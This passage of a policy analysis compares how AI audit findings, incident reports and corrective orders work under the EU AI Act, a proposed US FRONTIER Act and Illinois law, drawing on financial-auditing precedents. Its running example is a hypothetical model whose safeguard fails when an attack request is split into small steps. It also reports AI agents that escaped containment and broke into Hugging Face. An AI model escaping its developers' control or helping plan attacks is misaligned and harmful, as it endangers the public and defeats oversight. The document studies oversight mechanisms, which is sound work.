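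The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, and the bill doesn't limit how long the IVO may take to make one. A careful IVO might spend three weeks repeating its tests, and a timid one might call the same result a "concern", in which case the 72 hours would never start. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also so high that the duty would not cover a fault that would help someone kill 20 people.

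An IVO may also choose to refer a developer's violations to the federal Attorney General and to the state attorneys general who have opted in, but only violations of the bill's section on independent verification. A developer that ignored its own safety framework would be violating a different section. The IVO could describe that violation in its regular report to the Under Secretary, but the bill does not expressly allow it to refer the matter to a prosecutor.

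### Alerts from the European scientific panel

The AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to hire an auditor, so the AI Office cannot count on regular audit reports and relies heavily on what developers write about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter in which three advocacy groups complain that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

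The scientific panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the AI Office, is the nearest thing to an independent route. Under Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated class. An alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to demand documents, test the model and request measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

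The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Any panel member can begin preparing one, but at least half the panel plus one, or 31 of the 60, must vote to send it. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to use its powers or close the matter. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until it has the answer. The deadline is valuable because it binds the authority that receives the finding. In Illinois, by contrast, the agency and Attorney General must review developers' incident reports, but the state's Act sets no deadline for finishing the review.

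The panel's weak point is evidence, because it has no right of its own to test a model or see a developer's files. If at least 20 members agree, a rapporteur (a member the Commission has appointed to lead a task) can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from the developer. The AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may read the documents. At least 28 of the 31 members voting for an alert would then have to trust their colleagues' account of documents they could not read.

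The panel's expertise partly makes up for this. The European Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage, lead author of the proposal for four AI Assurance Levels, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests frontier models. Such experts may recognize a dangerous result from public evidence alone. But what experts learn while testing a model under contract may be confidential, so the people who know most about a fault may be unable to include it in an alert.

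There is no public record of the scientific panel issuing an alert. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, so the panel could not have issued any for the first ten of those twelve months. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November and does not mention an alert.

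That silence is weak evidence, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts. Still, the panel seems to have worked mainly as an adviser so far. It supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those requests asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment and what the companies had changed afterward. An alert would have added little, since newspapers had already reported the incidents. Alerts will matter more when panel members learn of a fault that the AI Office does not know about.

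### Complaints and incident reports

Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission under Article 89 if they suspect the model's developer has broken the Act. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the complainant emails a signed form that explains why it qualifies to complain, sets out its case and attaches any evidence it has. A company that sells a hospital assistant based on Harrow's model might be the first to notice that the model gives dangerous answers.

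The company would also have good reasons to keep quiet, because the form is not anonymous and the company depends on Harrow for its product. Under the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the accused developer's outside lawyers and experts may later see them. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the developer's need to see it. The developer cannot see the scientific panel's internal papers, so a company with sensitive evidence might do better to interest a panel member. A complainant has the right to comment before the Commission closes proceedings that it opened because of the complaint, but has no such right if the Commission never opens any.

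A university researcher with no professional connection to a model's developer cannot use any of the EU's three channels to report a fault in the model. The AI Office's general complaints tool covers AI systems, such as finished chatbots, but not the duties that apply to models. Only companies that build on the model can complain under Article 89. The anonymous whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to the developer, including contractors, so an evaluator hired by the developer could probably use it. The researcher can still write to the AI Office, but it would have no duty to reply.

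Illinois will open its incident-reporting channel to any member of the public, and the federal FRONTIER Act would do the same, with a promise of confidentiality. Both use the term "critical safety incident", but the bill defines it much more broadly. In Illinois, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, while the bill counts either event on its own. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape. Illinois would have required a report only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

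Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under both texts, officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public. Neither text's definition of an incident covers a safeguard that fails in a test, because nothing has yet gone wrong outside the test. If an evaluator reported such a failure through the public channel, officials would have no duty to read the report.

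### One finding in three systems

Harrow's model has a safeguard that should stop it from planning attacks on hospitals. On day 0 an evaluator splits a request for such a plan into small steps, and the safeguard fails. Suppose the evaluator needs ten days to confirm the result, a yearly auditor finishes its report on day 60, and everyone takes all the time the law allows. Harrow redacts the description of the failure on cybersecurity grounds wherever it can.

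| Route | Who delivers the finding | When an official can read it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, yearly audit | Harrow, by day 90, with the failure blacked out | No date |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Harrow, with a full copy for the Under Secretary | About day 90 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO, imminent catastrophic risk | The IVO, to the Secretary of Commerce | Day 13 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO, model passed an earlier assessment | The IVO, to the Under Secretary | Day 17 |
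| FRONTIER Act, IVO, first assessment | The IVO, to the Under Secretary | Up to about day 180 |
| EU, the AI Office's own evaluation | The AI Office's staff or appointed experts | About day 10 |
| EU, scientific panel | The panel, after a majority vote | The day of the vote, with no deadline for holding one |
| EU, complaint by a company using the model | The company | The day it sends the form, if it ever does |

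The Illinois result may be worse than the table suggests, because the auditor checks only whether Harrow has complied with the rules on its framework. The failed safeguard belongs in the report if it shows Harrow broke those rules, for instance by not providing a protection its framework promised. If the framework promised nothing about requests made in small steps, the auditor could write an accurate report without mentioning the failure.

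The FRONTIER Act produces the widest range of dates for the same fault. The Secretary would learn of it in under two weeks if the IVO judged the danger imminent, but the Under Secretary might wait half a year if the IVO was new to Harrow and judged the danger serious but not imminent. These dates assume that Harrow is large enough to need an IVO. If a smaller developer needed only the yearly audit, the Under Secretary would see the finding after about three months.

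In the EU, the AI Office learns of a fault almost at once when it tests a model itself, because the Commission appoints the experts and they work on its behalf. But the AI Office must first have decided to evaluate that model. If an evaluator working for the developer finds the fault, no European statute obliges the evaluator to tell the AI Office. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice undertake to give the AI Office their own safety reports on their models and to keep them up to date. If the developer has signed, the finding could reach the AI Office in the developer's words, when the developer finishes revising its report.

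### What financial auditors must report

American and British law settled the same question differently for accountants decades ago. Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, gives the company the first chance to report. An auditor that finds a likely illegal act must inform the company's management and make sure that its audit committee, a group of directors, knows about it. The auditor must report to the full board only if it concludes that the act materially affects the accounts, that senior managers have not dealt with it properly, and that their failure to do so will probably force the auditor to qualify its opinion or resign.

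The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy, it must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns. The company therefore can't keep the finding from the SEC by doing nothing. Illinois also has the developer report first, but it doesn't require the auditor to report if the developer fails to.

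Auditors have seldom reported to the SEC under Section 10A. The US Government Accountability Office counted 29 such reports from 1996 to May 2003, or about four a year. In a separate review, it found that 845 companies had announced corrections to their accounts because of irregularities between January 1997 and June 2002. Many of those irregularities were not illegal acts, and some managers will have fixed the problem after their auditor warned them, as the law intends. Still, the gap suggests that under the three conditions most problems never reach the SEC.

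British law requires auditors of financial firms to report some suspected violations directly to the regulator, without going through the company first. After the fraudulent bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, an official inquiry recommended turning auditors' right to report to bank supervisors into a duty, and the government did so in 1994. Under the current rules, an auditor must tell the regulator if it reasonably believes that the firm may have broken a requirement in a way that could be materially significant to the regulator. The law protects auditors that report in good faith from claims that they breached confidentiality.

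Auditors sometimes fail to report even under this lower threshold. In 2011 a House of Lords committee found that bank auditors and regulators had met too rarely before the financial crisis, and called this a dereliction of duty by both. The Financial Conduct Authority first fined an audit firm in 2024, when PwC paid £15 million for failing to report suspicions about London Capital & Finance, which sold high-risk bonds to the public. PwC's staff had encountered aggression and misleading information while checking the company's 2016 accounts, and they suspected fraud. They eventually satisfied themselves that the accounts were accurate and told the regulator nothing. London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019, owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people.

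These cases suggest that the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral is less reliable than it sounds. Like Section 10A, it applies only after the auditor reaches a grave conclusion about its own client, and an auditor under commercial pressure can usually find a milder one. The ordinary reports are safer because an IVO can file one without accusing anyone, and the Under Secretary receives the evidence whether or not the IVO finds it alarming. Congress would gain more by shortening the six months than the 72 hours.

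### Audits with no enforcer at the other end

New York City requires employers to publish a summary of their hiring software audits but not to send the audits to the city. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent yearly audit of software that plays a large part in choosing whom to hire or promote. The auditor calculates how often the software favors each sex and ethnic group. The employer must post the summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose software selects women half as often as men can publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking this law.

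The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. A review published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the department had received two complaints about hiring software in the two years to June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about the software to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

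Many employers also seem to have published no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. Outsiders can't determine the true rate of compliance, because each employer decides whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, or that it uses no software the law covers.

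The Illinois law avoids some of these faults. The Attorney General and the agency will receive every audit report, and the agency will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so officials can see whose report is missing. They also have only a handful of companies to watch. But New York's experience is evidence against relying on publication alone, because job applicants had the strongest interest in the audits and hardly ever complained. A member of the public is even less likely to read a redacted report on catastrophic risk and spot its problems.

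### Whether a duty to refer makes companies less candid

Suppose an engineer at Harrow suspects that a safeguard is weak. She might mention it over lunch to a consultant who reports only to her managers. She would be more careful with an IVO that must tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours. Harrow's lawyers might sit in on interviews and advise staff to put less in writing, and the company might stop running tests whose results could embarrass it. The auditor would then have fewer findings to report, even if it passed on all of them.

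Experience in American aviation supports this worry. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards and near misses. Many distrusted the offer because the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots' licenses, took over the reports and began removing names before passing on the lessons. The system has since collected well over a million reports. NASA does, however, pass reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

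The worry that staff will keep quiet is weaker where the auditor does not depend on what they volunteer. An IVO would have a right to Harrow's records, systems and staff, and could test the safeguard directly. Even if an engineer kept her suspicion to herself, the model would still plan the attack when a tester asked in small steps. An Illinois auditor, whose right covers only "materials", depends much more on the company's goodwill.

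A duty to refer problems can also put less strain on an auditor's relationship with its client. If referral is optional, every referral looks like a betrayal, and clients will prefer firms that never make one. If it is required, a client has less reason to blame its auditor, and no rival can win the contract by promising to stay silent. This is a reason to make the IVO's optional referral of violations mandatory, at least for serious ones.

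Evidence from finance does not settle whether reporting to regulators makes companies less candid with their auditors. Companies have kept talking to their accountants for three decades under Section 10A, but the accountants have reported so rarely that clients may have seen little to fear. The case of London Capital & Finance suggests that a company with something to hide will mislead its auditor anyway, and that the auditor may notice. The companies that become less candid are probably mostly honest ones with half-formed doubts, and those doubts are worth hearing.

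That drawback comes more from the six-monthly reports, in which an IVO must include every deficiency it identifies, than from the emergency referral, which would be rare. Congress could let an IVO leave out the details of minor weaknesses that the developer repairs within, say, 30 days, and report only how many there were. It could also let engineers report their doubts to a neutral body. The FRONTIER Act's incident channel is confidential, but its reports go to the Under Secretary, whose office would also oversee the developers' compliance. This is closer to the FAA's 1975 arrangement than to NASA's.

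## Who can order changes, and on what evidence

Suppose officials in Brussels, Washington and Illinois have all read the full finding about Harrow, the invented company whose model will plan an attack on a hospital if the user splits the request into small steps. They want Harrow to repair the safeguard, for instance by making it judge whole conversations instead of single messages, but Harrow declines. Whether they can overrule Harrow depends on what the statute lets them order and how much they must prove first.

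### From a question to a withdrawal in the EU

The European Commission holds the European powers over general-purpose models. It usually begins with a request for information, which it can make without suspecting a breach. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its purpose, list what the developer has to supply, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The next step is an evaluation of the model, and the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, about it. The Commission's *Article 93* page lists the changes the Commission may then request.

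| Step | Evidence the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | No sign of wrongdoing, but the information must be necessary to assess compliance |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Documents that leave compliance unclear, or a large-scale risk to investigate |
| Request to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU (Article 93) | No stated threshold, but the request must be "necessary and appropriate" |
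| Request to mitigate a risk (Article 93) | An Article 92 evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a large-scale risk |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | No stated threshold, but the request must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Interim measures (implementing regulation, Article 5) | An apparent breach, and urgency because of a risk of serious damage |

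The Commission can request a repair at once if the AI Office's own Article 92 evaluation exposed Harrow's flaw. If a hospital software company sent in the same evidence with a complaint, the Commission could not rely on it to request the repair, because the concern must come from an Article 92 evaluation. The AI Office would first have to consult the Board, get access to the model and repeat the test. It could save time by appointing whoever found the flaw as its independent expert. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, it may appoint members of its scientific panel without inviting applications.

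The rule for withdrawing a model doesn't mention an evaluation. Read literally, it lets the Commission take Harrow's model off the market on weaker evidence than it needs to make Harrow repair its safeguard. Courts would probably not accept that result, because EU law bars authorities from imposing a heavier measure than its purpose requires. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91* page, also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product checks. Under those rules, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond.

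Another gap in Article 93 affects the most dangerous models. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but not with Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. If Harrow failed to assess its model, the Commission could fine it. But the Commission could request a specific safeguard only after evaluating the model itself.

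Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The fine may be too small to get a profitable model withdrawn. The developer in the earlier example has €40 billion in yearly turnover, including €10 billion from its leading model. If a quarter of that model's sales were in Europe, the European sales would exceed the maximum fine of €1.2 billion after about six months. The Commission could open a new case if the developer kept selling, but it could not impose daily fines. It also has no practical way to recall a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

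### Commitments in place of an order

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce a large-scale risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can do this without an evaluation, so within weeks of a complaint Harrow could be legally bound to repair its safeguard.

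The AI Office will probably use this route most, since it already prefers dialogue to formal powers. Its weakness is that the Commission might accept a remedy based on the developer's own description of the problem. Harrow, for example, might promise to block requests about hospitals without mentioning that the same trick would also expose power stations.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings against a developer if the developer breaks its commitments, if requested measures prove ineffective, if the Commission closed the case on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. This is only a partial safeguard, because the Commission must first find out that one of these things has happened, and it has no auditor inside the company to tell it. Commitments would be more effective if they gave the AI Office the right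 to repeat the original test every few months.

### Stopping a model before the investigation ends

Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available on the market. The Commission must first find an apparent breach of the AI Act and show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. Conversations in which Harrow's model planned working attacks might meet that test without a full evaluation.

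The regulation sets no end date for such a ban. It also allows interim measures only "before opening proceedings" for a fine. On a literal reading, the Commission would lose this power once it opened a case and would then have to rely on Article 93.

A developer could also argue that the power is invalid. The AI Act allows the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, but does not mention interim measures against models. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only describes how to do so quickly. A court might reject that argument. The developer would have to obey the order until the court ruled, unless the court suspended it.

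The threat of suspension alone has worked before. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August the Commission accepted its binding commitment not to bring them back. The rewards were a minor feature, however, and a developer would fight much harder for its leading model.

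The Commission has rarely used interim measures in competition law. Its 2019 order imposing them on the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in 18 years.

### Whether a refusal is enough to remove a model

The Commission's usual route to requesting mitigation depends on an evaluation's results, so a developer that blocks the evaluation also closes that route. The Commission would then have to choose between interim measures and a request to withdraw the model.

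Refusing access after a formal decision is itself a breach of the AI Act, so it would meet one of the two requirements for interim measures, an apparent infringement. But it does not show the other, a risk of serious damage, particularly if the developer has a plausible fear of theft. The Commission would need some other sign of danger, such as an incident, a warning from the scientific panel or test results from an older version of the model.

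To justify a withdrawal, the Commission would argue that removing the model is "necessary and appropriate" because nobody can check it. The developer would reply that the AI Act already sets a penalty for refusing access, and that lawmakers would have mentioned a sales ban if they had intended one, as US lawmakers did for drugs. The developer probably has the better case if the refusal is the Commission's only evidence. If the Commission also had ten conversations showing the hospital attack, it would have a good case for at least a temporary restriction, perhaps only for new customers or on the capability in question.

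It would help if the Commission published guidance that it will treat an unexplained refusal of access, combined with credible evidence of a serious risk, as grounds for restricting a model until the evaluation is finished. Developers would then know that they could lose sales as well as face a fine if they refuse.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or channels. The Secretary could also make the order conditional on safeguards, for example by forbidding Harrow to offer its model until the safeguard checked whole conversations.

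The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. A final order would need a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the developer asked for a hearing at the last moment and everyone took the maximum time, the sequence would run as follows.

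| Days after the provisional order | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | The Secretary must have sent a copy to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the matter after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

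The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding any hearing request. If that decision came on day 46, the provisional order would already have ended and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, so a dangerous model could go back on sale.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules define it as information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. A court might adopt that meaning. The bill requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published testing methods relevant to the finding, so a department that never published any could act on less analysis than one that had.

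No judge could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. For a developer whose leading model brings in €10 billion a year, a mistaken provisional order could cost about €1.2 billion in sales over 45 days, before any judge had considered whether the evidence justified the order.

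Disobeying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The same developer's model earns about three times that in a day, so the penalty might not make the developer stop. But the bill also requires a court to issue an injunction once the government shows that someone has broken the order or is about to. Anyone who willfully breaks the order, including an executive who directs the violation, faces up to ten years in prison.

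By default, the order would also cover fine-tuned and compressed versions of the restricted model, as well as new models trained largely on its outputs. Harrow could not avoid the order by releasing the same model under another name.

### How imminent is imminent

All of section 8 depends on the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines loosely. It means a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed disasters. Read literally, the definition covers a model as soon as it poses a foreseeable and material risk of such a disaster, even if no attack is planned.

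A developer would object that this makes "imminent" meaningless, and that Congress wouldn't use the word in the heading of an emergency power if it meant any risk at all. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide such questions themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The Secretary would therefore not know how strong the evidence had to be until a court ruled on an actual order.

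The required size of the harm is a firmer limit on the Secretary's power. An attack that shut down one small hospital for a day might not meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe, in which case the Secretary could do nothing under section 8, even if the danger were certain.

### The gap between a recommendation and an order

Below that threshold, the bill relies on the IVO, whose report must list the corrective actions needed to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a report that includes this opinion.

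No clause expressly requires the developer to carry out the recommendations. Harrow could meet every deadline while its model continued to plan attacks. It could reply that it intends to do nothing and, if the IVO called this inadequate, forward that opinion on time.

Four provisions come close to closing the gap, but none clearly does:

- The Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This could refer to developers, but it appears among the rules for IVOs, so it more naturally means that an IVO must correct its own failings.
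- The section on IVOs extends "corrective action obligations" to models that a company uses only internally. The phrase suggests that the drafters thought they had created such obligations, but the section contains only duties to respond and report.
- The Under Secretary may require another assessment to check whether the developer has implemented the recommendations. This would produce a second report of the same failure.
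- The Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction to enforce the section. A court can enforce only the duties the section contains, so it could order Harrow to answer the IVO but probably not to follow its advice.

A more promising route is the developer's own safety framework. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and large developers must comply with the frameworks they write. If the rules required every framework to include a procedure for adopting an IVO's recommendations, or for disputing them before a neutral expert, a developer that ignored a recommendation would break the law. It would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. The developer would probably argue that the Under Secretary had used a rule about documents to create a power that Congress left out.

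As written, the bill treats a broken promise more severely than an open refusal. A developer that promises to repair a safeguard without intending to has made a material misrepresentation, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO must also report any statement that later becomes inaccurate. A lawyer might therefore advise Harrow to promise as little as possible.

Refusing could still expose Harrow to lawsuits, since the bill does not shield developers from them. If the model later helped someone attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers could use the IVO's report to argue that Harrow knew of the fault and chose not to fix it. That risk might persuade a careful company, but it would do little to persuade one that considers an attack unlikely.

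### The case for earlier tools, and against them

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, has called for tools that officials could use earlier. In Harrow's case, the repair might take engineers two weeks and would cost far less now than a suspension would later. But with only an emergency order available, the Secretary has to leave the fault alone or declare an emergency. The Secretary may then be tempted to describe ordinary faults as imminent disasters, which would make the term mean less when a disaster really is imminent.

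There are good reasons for a high threshold too. An emergency order can stop a company's main business for weeks on evidence that no court has tested, and the person who signs it is a political appointee. Evaluators still disagree about what their tests prove, so an IVO may sometimes recommend a costly change that makes nobody safer. Detailed orders could also tie a company to one repair even if a better one appears a month later.

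Making the IVO's advice binding by itself would raise a constitutional problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors, partly because it gave government power to private parties. An IVO differs from those producers because it is independent of the companies it assesses, but a public official would still need to make the final decision.

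These objections apply mainly to suspensions and to private firms giving orders. They are much weaker against a power to order a specific repair after a hearing. American bank regulators have had both kinds of power for decades. They can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice after giving notice and offering a hearing, which must normally take place 30 to 60 days after the notice. When waiting could seriously harm the bank, they can issue a temporary order at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to set it aside.

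Congress could add a similar step to the FRONTIER Act. If the IVO found a serious deficiency and called the developer's response inadequate, the Under Secretary could order a repair after a hearing, without having to show that disaster was imminent. The developer could propose a different repair if it worked as well. Since the model would stay on sale during the hearing, a mistaken order would cost the company the price of a repair instead of €1.2 billion in sales.

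### Illinois can fine but hardly repair

The Illinois law provides even less. It does not let the Attorney General seek a fine for the sale of a dangerous model, and it gives the state's emergency management agency no procedure for ordering changes to a model.

At most, the state could hold Harrow to its framework. If the framework promised to safeguard against attack planning across a whole conversation, failing to do so would be a violation, and Harrow might repair the model to avoid further fines. But even if a court were willing to add an order to the fine, it could only require Harrow to keep its promises, and Harrow could rewrite the framework to promise less.

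Illinois could also use its older consumer law, which lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop deceptive business practices. That would work if Harrow had told hospitals that its model could not help attackers. A court would more likely order Harrow to stop making the claim than to change the model, although the two orders might have much the same effect on a company that sells to hospitals.

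### What the EU has done with its powers

The Commission began with information requests in August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent them. Mondaq's date probably comes from the Commission's announcements. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, and the Commission confirmed them on 1 September.

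The safety requests went to some of the leading developers and covered how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, and how they monitor models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests also covered the access developers give to outside evaluators and what developers do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. The AI Act, like the FRONTIER Act, does not oblige a developer to adopt an outside evaluator's advice, but the AI Office can use these requests to find out which advice a company ignored and decide which models to test first.

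The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents gave the AI Office its first specific case. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office followed the October requests for information with more detailed questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

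According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. An information request cannot produce facts that the developer doesn't have. If she is right, the AI Office will need to examine the companies' logs and test the models itself, which means using Article 92.

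It has not publicly done so. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. The formal proceedings that the Commission is preparing could lead to a fine but would not by themselves change a model or a test environment. To get such changes, the Commission would need commitments from the companies or a request under Article 93.

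The Commission may also have to defend its jurisdiction. The AI Act exempts research, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers incidents during testing. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess risks from their internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The argument is reasonable for a company that already has other models on the European market, but it is harder to apply to one that has sold nothing there.

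### What American authorities have done

The US government has acted much faster, using export-control law, which was not written for AI safety. A Commerce Department order under that law on 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

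The department acted quickly, but export-control law does not generally require it to publish its evidence or hold a hearing before it acts, and exempts these decisions from the ordinary court review of agency actions. The department could therefore take two models out of use without having to justify the decision to anyone outside the government. It also did not have to say what change would bring the models back, whereas an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to.

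Section 8 would be the only means by which federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in court. But if the department said it was restricting a model to keep technology from foreign rivals, it could argue that section 8 did not apply, and a judge would have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the motive.

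Even if section 8 had applied, it might not have shortened the 18-day June episode. Under the bill, Anthropic could have asked for a hearing by 22 June, and the Secretary could have taken until 22 July to decide. One provisional order would have covered the whole episode, with no written finding and no court review of the evidence. But Anthropic would normally have received notice and a chance to fix the problem, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

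California took a slower route and sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging, the Los Angeles Times reported, that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A state that sues must prove its case with evidence the company can contest, and it can demand internal documents. If it wins, a court may be able to order changes as well as payment. But a contested case of this size can take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models involved.

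Lawsuits will probably remain important whatever Congress does, because section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would still let a state sue a developer under ordinary state rules on negligence or unfair business practices. Such suits usually begin after harm has occurred, so they would be a poor way to deal with Harrow's safeguard, which has so far failed only in tests.

### Whether regulators have the people and the tools

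An authority can make little use of a power to order changes if it lacks the staff to judge the evidence. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, an advocacy group, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than double the two teams' present combined size.

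Whether the AI Office has enough safety staff depends on how many models it tries to examine. If each evaluation took six people two months, the 38 safety staff could complete about 38 a year, provided they did nothing else. That would not cover two models a year from each of the more than 30 companies that received requests in August. Evaluating four models a year from each of the five leading developers would take about half of the team's time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, argued to Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

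The Commission will have more trouble finding enough experts who know these models well than getting the computing power to test them. It can require a developer to provide access to the infrastructure that runs the model, so it doesn't need its own machines to run it. It can hire evaluators through public tenders, but its check of their recent contracts with AI developers could rule out some of the most experienced.

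The FRONTIER Act would leave most testing to the IVOs. It includes no funding for a government laboratory, and its only fees would pay for the register of large developers. It also gives the Commerce Department no right to test a model itself. The Under Secretary could read the IVO's full report and supporting materials and ask for another assessment, but would depend on the same licensed firms for the evidence.

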